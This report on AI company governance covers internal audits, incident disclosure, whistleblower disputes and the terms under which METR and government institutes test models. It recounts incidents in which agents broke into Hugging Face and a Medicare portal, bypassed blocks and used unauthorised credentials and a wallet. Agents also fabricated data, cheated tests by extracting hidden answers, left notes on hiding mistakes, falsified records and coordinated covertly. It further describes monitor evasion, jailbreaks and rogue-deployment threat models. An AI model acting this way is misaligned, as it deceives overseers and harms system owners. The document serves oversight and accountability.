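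The case for holding internal models to the same standard as public ones is that they are at least as capable and often have more access. But if a model needed finished safeguards before anyone could use it, researchers would struggle to develop those safeguards. A public release also exposes a model to millions of strangers, some of them criminals, while a company knows its employees and can dismiss them.

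The limit on acceptable harm should be the same for internal models as for public ones, but the tests should differ. A filter for biology questions matters less when the only users are 50 vetted researchers. Tests for unauthorised actions matter more, because an internal agent can reach valuable systems. The requirements should rise with the access the model gets. A model that only answers questions could go to staff after a brief check. One that can change training code, or that runs without its usual safeguards next to shared systems, should face a stricter review than most public releases.

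## Internal audit, incident reports and employees who object

OpenAI found the gap in its monitoring of hacking tests only after its models had broken into Hugging Face. It had at least three chances to find the gap sooner. An auditor could have compared the list of tests with the list of monitored jobs, staff could have investigated the smaller incidents of May and June together, or an employee who noticed the gap could have reported it.

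### One audit from start to finish

Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, published an early internal audit method for AI in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). Under this method, auditors work alongside a product team before launch. They establish what the system is for and whom it could harm, map the people involved, collect documents, test the system, compare the results with the company's stated principles and plan how to reduce the risks. The paper illustrates the method with an invented company that wants a photo booth to take a picture whenever it detects a smile. The smile detection might work less well for some groups of people than others.

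The documents let someone check later which warnings the company received and what it did about them. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share their employer's interests. Two of Raji's co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had left Google by February 2021 after the disputes described earlier.

Gomez and colleagues propose giving auditors more protection by having them report to the board, as internal auditors at banks do. They illustrate the process with invented examples. The following audit combines those examples with a few extra figures.

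The head of the unit, called the chief audit executive, starts with a register that scores each risk by likelihood and impact. A catastrophic cyberattack by an outside user and theft of the model each score 15, while misuse of an unreleased model by staff scores 8. The cyberattack risk is also rising, so the auditors trace how such an attack could happen and list the controls that should prevent or contain it, including capability tests, classifiers, user monitoring and the incident response team. The audit plan allots 80 working days in the third quarter to incident response, which nobody has tested. The board approves the plan, so the response team's managers can't quietly drop the audit.

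The auditors then collect evidence by reading the team's procedures, interviewing its members, studying records of past incidents and practice exercises, and inspecting the tools for containing an attack. They need to know whether the control would work if everyone followed the procedures, and whether it works in practice. To test the second point, they might try to reconstruct a sample of 20 past incidents from the logs. Suppose they can reconstruct only 14, because the company's systems deleted the conversations from the other six on the normal schedule before anyone investigated. The team then can't learn what caused those six incidents, even if its procedures are well designed.

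The auditors report this to managers and the board as a medium-risk finding and recommend keeping flagged conversations for 90 days. The information security department takes responsibility for making the change by an agreed deadline. After the deadline, the auditors ask for proof. An email confirming the new setting would be weak evidence, so they might pick some flagged conversations that are 80 days old and check that the company still has them. If it doesn't, the finding stays open and the auditors report it to the board again.

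### Who audits, how often and with what access

An audit unit can examine models, the systems around them or the way managers make decisions. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they are expensive and become outdated quickly as users find new jailbreaks. Audits of decision-making cost less and stay valid for longer, but they can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for incidents but had not fixed a known software flaw.

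Gomez and colleagues lean towards a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Employees know the systems and can see sensitive material without sending it elsewhere, but outsiders may doubt that they can audit their own employer impartially. A unit that recruits safety researchers also needs to wait before letting them audit controls they helped to build. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, though it may also want to sell the company consulting work. A company can change its arrangement later, as did Monzo, a British bank that began with a fully outsourced unit and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

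Audits are harder to time at an AI company than at a bank. Companies usually audit their highest-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. An annual audit of a model's safeguards could be three models out of date by the time of the next audit. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks but gives less certainty. Automated checks can run continuously, but someone has to audit the software that does the checking. More frequent audits also mean safety staff spend more time answering auditors' questions.

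The evidence auditors can see limits what they can conclude. From policies and organisation charts alone, they can judge only what the company intends. Incident records and interviews show what people do, and logs and test results show whether technical controls work. Giving auditors a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, creates a risk of theft. A company can reduce that risk with a secure room and monitored sessions, or withhold the weights and accept a weaker audit opinion.

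This design comes from other industries, and Gomez and colleagues offer no results from an AI company that has tried it. An audit unit also depends on a board that acts on its reports. Still, auditors are good at finding faults like the gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which could be spotted by comparing two lists, without predicting how a model would misbehave.

### What an incident record is for

Auditors can examine only a few controls at a time, but incident records cover everything staff notice, provided that people also record failures that did no harm. A useful entry states what the model did, which safeguards were on, when it happened and when someone discovered it. The gap between the two dates measures how well the company's monitoring works.

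Severity levels decide how quickly people respond. A company might review low-severity cases once a week, but wake a manager and pause the work for a critical one. Grading by actual harm alone would be a mistake. If an agent tries a stolen password that has expired, it does no harm, but the attempt is as worrying as a successful one. In May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents using an unapproved message channel, which by itself probably looked minor.

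METR wants companies to conduct root-cause reviews of the worst cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would determine which models were involved, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they might have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the company's planned fix would remove it. METR thinks independent researchers should lead these reviews, or at least examine them closely. A full review could take weeks or months, so a company might publish basic facts first.

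One of OpenAI's own cases shows how a repair can leave the root cause in place. An internal model tried to get hospital data from a government website, which blocked its request. The model got round the block and downloaded 24 years of records on hospital beds, although it had questioned several times in its chain of thought whether this was ethical. Cutting off its internet access would stop a repeat. But the AI system that graded the model's work had marked some of the resulting answers correct, so training may have rewarded the model for bypassing the block. If so, the model could try to get round other obstacles too, even without internet access.

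OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access during training and evaluation and improved its grading. But the graders can also misbehave. On 6 October, one tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings in an evaluation.

### OpenAI's 19 published cases

Both cases come from a public list that OpenAI started in September 2026. Researchers and journalists had just revealed, before the company did, that its agents had been using a German wiki page as a message board. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI conceded its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" and promised a regular system. The system is voluntary, so OpenAI can leave cases out.

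In one of the first six cases, an unreleased version of Astra wrote notes telling its future self to feel "no obligation to be subservient", and did so 27 times during training. GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes about hiding mistakes, one of which read "Be transparent only if asked." Another model used exposed credentials without permission to look for earnings figures for a Californian county, failed to find them and made some up.

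By 16 October the list had grown to 19 cases, most of them from May or June. OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The four newest cases all dated from June, and OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September. OpenAI rated two of the four critical: the hospital download and a case in which a model changed an organisation's live systems while looking up public data. In another of the four, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and spent money from it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

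The count of 19 entries is a poor measure of how often OpenAI's models misbehave, because a single entry can cover many occurrences, as with the 27 notes, and a company that searches harder will find more. The late discoveries are more informative because they show that agents' actions went unnoticed for months. OpenAI's wider monitoring should now shorten the delay between an incident and its discovery. Outsiders can check this if the company keeps publishing both dates.

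Other developers have similar problems. METR's report on early 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It drew on models and private information from Anthropic, Google and Meta as well as OpenAI. Some of the agents faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

### The Medicare breach

The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how slow discovery and disclosure can affect the victim. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get private data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

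Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
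| From the internal record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office learning of the breach | 9 days |

The first delay was a monitoring failure, and the search that ended it must have been large. The second is harder to excuse. Checking a finding takes time, but a company can warn the owner of a system before it has finished investigating. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real, and until then anyone else who found it might have used it too.

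OpenAI also sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The email accurately described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had identified, but it read more like a routine tip than an admission that the company's agent had broken in. A phone call to the agency's head of security would probably have saved several days. The government's own staff then took more than a week to tell the prime minister's office.

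OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave a similar assurance when he announced the breach (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But he complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

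When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies earlier in 2026, OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with governments if a model reached one of the company's capability thresholds and posed a serious, uncontrolled risk to public safety. Those conditions might not cover a break-in like this one. Meta promised to update a model's published safety report after a major incident. The institute found no commitment from xAI or Mistral. Some new laws set reporting deadlines, but a company that wants to warn victims quickly also needs a list of contacts and a person whose job is to call them.

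### The 2024 dispute over exit agreements

Some failures are never logged. If a manager drops a test to meet a launch date, the only record may be what the people in the room remember. They need a safe way to report it, including after they leave the company.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, refused to sign despite expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and apologised for the clause, which he said he hadn't known about. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

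That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. Their most contested request was that companies not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

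OpenAI has since told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses can restrict what people say in public but not what they report internally or to regulators. It keeps non-disparagement terms only where both sides have agreed not to criticise each other.

### How the whistleblowing policies compare

For its Summer 2026 index, the institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, based mainly on international standards. The table shows the averages for the four highest-scoring companies.

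| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Investigation of reports | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Checks that the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Rules specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

xAI averaged 1.0 and the other four companies 0.5 or less. The top three are too close for their order to matter much, but their policies have different weaknesses. Anthropic was the only one of the four to get any credit for letting investigators hold an anonymous conversation with the person who reported a problem. It scored zero for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, on which OpenAI and Google had full marks. OpenAI alone had full marks for acknowledging a report within seven days and reporting back within three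 months.

None of the nine companies received credit for monitoring retaliation in the year after an investigation, or for measuring how well its system works. A manager who waits six months before giving a critic a bad review might escape notice. Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, so AI developers could do the same. The institute also suggests an anonymous staff survey, with a target of at least 70% agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

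A company's conduct can be worse than its policy. Meta bans a long list of forms of retaliation, but it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book, with a penalty of $50,000 a breach. At Google DeepMind, an AI engineer has claimed that the company unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

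### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of what the researchers had shared, or with whom.

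The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and in posts on X, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that he had been given no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

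Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a rule on confidential information while trying to make a product safer, and a company can enforce the same rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Readers can't tell from the public statements alone which account is closer to the truth. They would need to know what the messages said, what the policy was at the time, and how OpenAI had treated other staff who shared similar material. The board's Safety and Security Committee could ask an outside lawyer to examine this evidence and publish the conclusion without revealing confidential information.

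The policy offered little help in a case like Korbak's. The Future of Life Institute had given OpenAI 0 out of 10 for protecting people who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, and 2 for protecting reports that the company had misled evaluators, regulators or the public. Anthropic and Google scored 10 on both. OpenAI's policy protects reports to agencies that enforce the law, but not reports to METR, which is a private nonprofit.

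The dismissals may affect people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Dent (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that the three researchers warned that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissal could have a "chilling" effect on employees. An employee who doesn't know which message led to a colleague's dismissal may stop sending messages altogether. The dispute came only weeks after OpenAI began introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally, which Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Even if the dismissals were justified, OpenAI needs to tell its staff much more precisely what they may say to an evaluator.

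David Robinson explained his resignation from OpenAI the same month in an essay for The Atlantic, which compared AI development with safety-critical industries. In aviation, one such industry, American pilots can report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The system works partly because pilots mostly report unintentional mistakes. An AI researcher who objects to an executive's deliberate decision is more exposed, and would need protection from the employer as well as from the regulator.

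### Where confidentiality should end

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as unrepaired flaws and gaps in their monitoring. An employee may also see only part of the evidence and raise a false alarm. If leaks become common, executives will share less with their own staff, and fewer people will be able to notice a problem.

These reasons apply much more strongly to the public than to a board member, a regulator or an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement. The limits should therefore depend on who receives the information. Nothing about safety should be off limits to the board or a regulator. When a company appoints an outside investigator, its staff should be free to answer any question within the investigation's scope. The investigator's own confidentiality agreement can protect the company's secrets.

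Going public should be a last resort, for when internal channels and regulators have failed or serious harm is close. Even then, an employee can usually describe the danger without publishing the technical details. The institute gave Google full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media in such cases, OpenAI half marks, and Anthropic and Meta none.

Many disputes will be about smaller questions, such as whether a researcher can share a particular chart with METR. A company could name a lawyer outside the research and product teams to answer these questions within two working days, and keep a record of each answer. Researchers who followed the advice could use the record to prove they had permission, and outsiders could use it to check the company's case if it dismissed someone for ignoring the advice.

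## What outside testers are allowed to see

An outside tester usually works under an agreement with the AI company that covers what the tester can examine, how long the work lasts and what the tester may publish. METR's work has ranged from testing Chinese models that anyone could download, without involving their developers, to having one of its researchers spend three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the company's monitors.

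### From the public product to the company's own systems

Anyone with an account can test a public product, usually without the developer's help. METR has tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family this way, according to the list of evaluations in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But customers are already using the product by then, so a warning may come too late for some of them. Testers given an early version can report a flaw while the company still has time to fix it. OpenAI has given outsiders early snapshots since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

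OpenAI has let outside testers who study its models' hacking and biology capabilities compare versions with and without safeguards, because a refusal can hide what a model can do. If only the version without safeguards gives dangerous help, the public's protection depends on those safeguards, so the tester knows to try to break them next.

Seeing a model's raw chain of thought can change how testers interpret a good result. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly, or "sandbag", if a high score might lead its developer to remove an ability or block the release. The model answered almost every question correctly, so a tester who saw only the answers would have recorded a clean pass. But in 52% of the samples from this test, the model's reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples, according to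 OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

Other facts are in a company's documents and can't be found by testing a model. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

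The difference mattered because doubling the pace of progress is one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. They also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold, which readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

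A tester with access to a company's own systems can check whether a control works as the company describes it. The METR researcher at Anthropic acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) therefore concludes that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. METR's *Updates* reports that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks on a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

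Each increase in access also gives outsiders more to leak. Under the confidentiality rules outlined in METR (2026), METR shares information about unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code names. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies therefore have a security reason to be careful about access, as well as an interest in avoiding embarrassment.

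### Who sets the terms

The company normally chooses the tester, so a tester who wants access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Payment can add to this pressure. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. This rules out paying for a favorable result, but a firm that earns much of its income from such assessments still has to think about getting its next contract.

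METR refuses payment from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It depends on other donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It does use large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses. If a company withdrew those credits, METR could probably pay for ordinary model use from its donations, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model or a private risk report.

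Testers can find only what their time allows, and an agreed list of questions can exclude a whole subject. A company's right to approve publication matters most when the result is bad. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts. One requires testers to get written approval before publishing, and treats anything an unreleased model produces, and even the terms of the contract, as confidential. Another lets researchers publish results from a publicly available version. A tester under the first contract who finds a serious flaw before launch needs the company's permission to warn anyone else.

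OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking confidentiality is reasonable, since a tester may not know which details would help a competitor. Approving factual accuracy gives the company broader power, because disagreements about risk are often about facts. The company could instead send corrections and let the tester decide whether to accept them.

### What the industry counts as good practice

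The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outsiders:

- **Confirmation:** they check the company's own tests, by repeating them or reviewing the methods and reasoning.
- **Robustness:** they apply their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards.
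- **Supplementation:** they provide expertise or staff that the company lacks.

Having outsiders review a company's tests instead of repeating them can be sensible when the original work was very expensive. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It asked outsiders to review this work, changed its training process in response, and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. But the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a review of methods can miss mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test.

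The forum's rule is to give testers "only the minimum information necessary". This protects trade secrets, but the company and the testers may not know what is necessary until the work has begun. The forum asks for independent judgment, sound methods, relevant expertise and good security, but its list of key elements doesn't include a right to publish an unwelcome conclusion.

OpenAI's May 2026 guide gives more useful advice on how to report a test. It recommends that testers first state whether they are estimating a model's full ability, testing safeguards or comparing systems. They should then describe the harness, meaning the tools, instructions and software around the model, and the budget of time and computing power. The budget can affect the result. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by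 up to 59% and was still rising, so even the higher score was only a lower bound on the model's ability.

Testers should also check for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers removed the successes that involved cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI does not specify how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, the subject of much of METR's recent work.

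### METR's work at four companies

METR has published the main terms of its 2026 assessments. It took no payment for them.

| Assessment | What METR could see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies, May | Their most capable internal models, raw chain of thought and some non-public facts | Could withhold non-public evidence but had no editorial control |
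| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The final model, a version without safeguards, raw chain of thought and written answers from OpenAI | Had to approve the post |
| Hugging Face break-in, August | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chain of thought, messages between agents, and interviews with nine researchers | Could redact non-public information |
| Anthropic's research speed, November | Internal data on performance, compute and staffing, and interviews with about 15 employees | Could redact non-public information |

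For the Frontier Risk Report, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and wrote a private report for each. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but METR kept control of the text. METR worked under agreements it had negotiated with help from a law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026).

This access let METR conclude that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large group from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected hiding and sustaining a large group to become much more plausible within months.

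Each company's most capable model could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so a monitor had something to read. Part of the evidence for this limit came from information about how the models were built. A tester using only the finished product could have seen that models did worse without written reasoning, but could not have established that their design made long unwritten reasoning impossible. This evidence soon went out of date because Astra, released that September, can do part of its reasoning in a form people can't read.

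Separating facts from conclusions is a good arrangement, but the separation isn't complete. If a company has ten incidents on record and approves disclosure of only the six mildest, METR can still write that it is worried, but its conclusion will look stronger than the evidence readers can see. In its later assessments, METR had the right to say that a company had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which at least warns readers.

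### A measurement spoiled by cheating

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model can complete it half the time. But METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

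The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating also left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

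METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI would review its report only for confidentiality, and METR did not change its conclusions because of the review. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An informal understanding is enough when both sides expect a favourable result, but it is much weaker protection if the tester concludes that a company should cancel a launch.

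METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and shared the incidents. A company that catches and reports ordinary cheating is more likely to notice something worse. This conclusion gives companies credit for disclosing bad news, as testers should if they want companies to disclose more of it.

### Six days at OpenAI

For the August investigation, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, working on contract for METR, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about matters such as which models took part, how agents reasoned and cooperated, and whether they hid what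 they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

Under the agreement, the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's fixes were adequate. The investigators also couldn't run the prototype behind most of the attack. Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the prototype had done, but they couldn't change the task to see whether it behaved better.

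OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by a search for signs of intrusion that could miss agents using the message board for other purposes. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. By the third visit they also had 1,196 transcripts chosen because the agents had used the board, some of which were also in the first set. They traced 100 random messages to their senders and estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

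METR revised and expanded its findings substantially after each return visit, so a report based on the first two days would have been much weaker. The investigators had no right to return and depended on OpenAI's invitation. Future agreements could include a right to return, at least when the first set of data proves incomplete.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. The work used about $400,000 of free credits and required a version of Sol without its hacking filters, because the filters had interfered with the analysis.

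### Whether the August work was independent

Critics argued that OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent inquiry without submitting to one. OpenAI invited the investigators, set the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the data and could redact the result. METR also needs OpenAI's goodwill to take part in the next investigation. The critics also thought it unsafe to rely on a model to investigate its own misconduct, since a model that was conspiring with others could hide the evidence.

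METR's account supports part of this criticism. Its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase others. METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions and said that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

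Defenders can point to what the investigators found. The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 that joined the attack. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. This corrected a common account, reported by The Decoder, that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. Some had also learned to falsify the record of their actions, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale tests of this.

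Hiding the answers more carefully would not have stopped agents that already had them. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, based partly on the outside work. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report gave a fuller account of events before and after the attack but left out the specific prompt that staff had given the agents.

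The findings show that the investigation was valuable, but they don't resolve the objection about control, because investigators can discover new facts even when limits on their work keep them from finding more damaging ones. The excluded questions about training, safeguards and repairs were among those on which OpenAI had the most to lose. Readers can put a good deal of trust in what the investigators wrote about the agents, but it isn't outside approval of how OpenAI handled the incident.

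### Longer access at Anthropic, with most of the evidence removed

For its next large assessment, METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and it tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

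Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The omissions matter because the estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check why METR settled on about two. Anthropic's reason for withholding the material is plausible, since a detailed account of how it improves its models could help its rivals. A second reviewer bound by the same confidentiality rules could read the redacted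 evidence and report whether it supports the conclusion. This would give the public more confidence without revealing anything to competitors.

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test models before release under voluntary arrangements. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Government testers don't depend on AI companies for income, and they can bring in specialists with classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside help particularly useful in these areas because developers may lack the data they need.

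When the British institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got forbidden hacking help on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build software that applied the method automatically throughout a long task. OpenAI cites this as a reason to test safeguards against attackers with custom tools, since tests using only simple prompts would have overstated the protection.

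In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A specific bug like this is easier to fix quickly than a model's general tendency to deceive.

When testing is voluntary, the company sets the timetable. When OpenAI launched Astra, the British institute hadn't finished some of its tests and had no power to make OpenAI wait. Governments also have interests of their own. A security agency may want to keep a model's hacking ability secret in order to use it, and a ministry courting AI investment may not want to embarrass a large developer.

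### Rivals, bounty hunters and uninvited researchers

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than its own models to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

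A rival AI company has the expertise to run difficult tests and doesn't need the other company's approval to stay in business. But it also has a commercial reason to choose tests that its competitor does badly on. Other researchers can check for this bias if both companies publish their methods. Developers are unlikely to let rivals examine unreleased models or internal documents, so these tests can't replace the deeper kinds of access.

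Bug bounties pay people for finding particular flaws. In one early Anthropic programme, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past a prototype set of classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 the company opened a revised version to the public for about a week. Four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000. The two versions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a limited group's failure to break a system is weak evidence that the system is secure.

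In a bug bounty, the company decides which flaws it will pay for. OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten biology and chemistry questions, and required participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Such a programme is good at finding ways past a filter, but it gives participants no reason to investigate whether the filter covers the right dangers or whether managers ignored an earlier warning.

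Researchers who test a product without an invitation can choose any question, but they take a legal risk. Many companies' terms of use forbid attempts to get round safeguards, which a safety tester may need to do. A company can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover research that doesn't involve breaking security, such as testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

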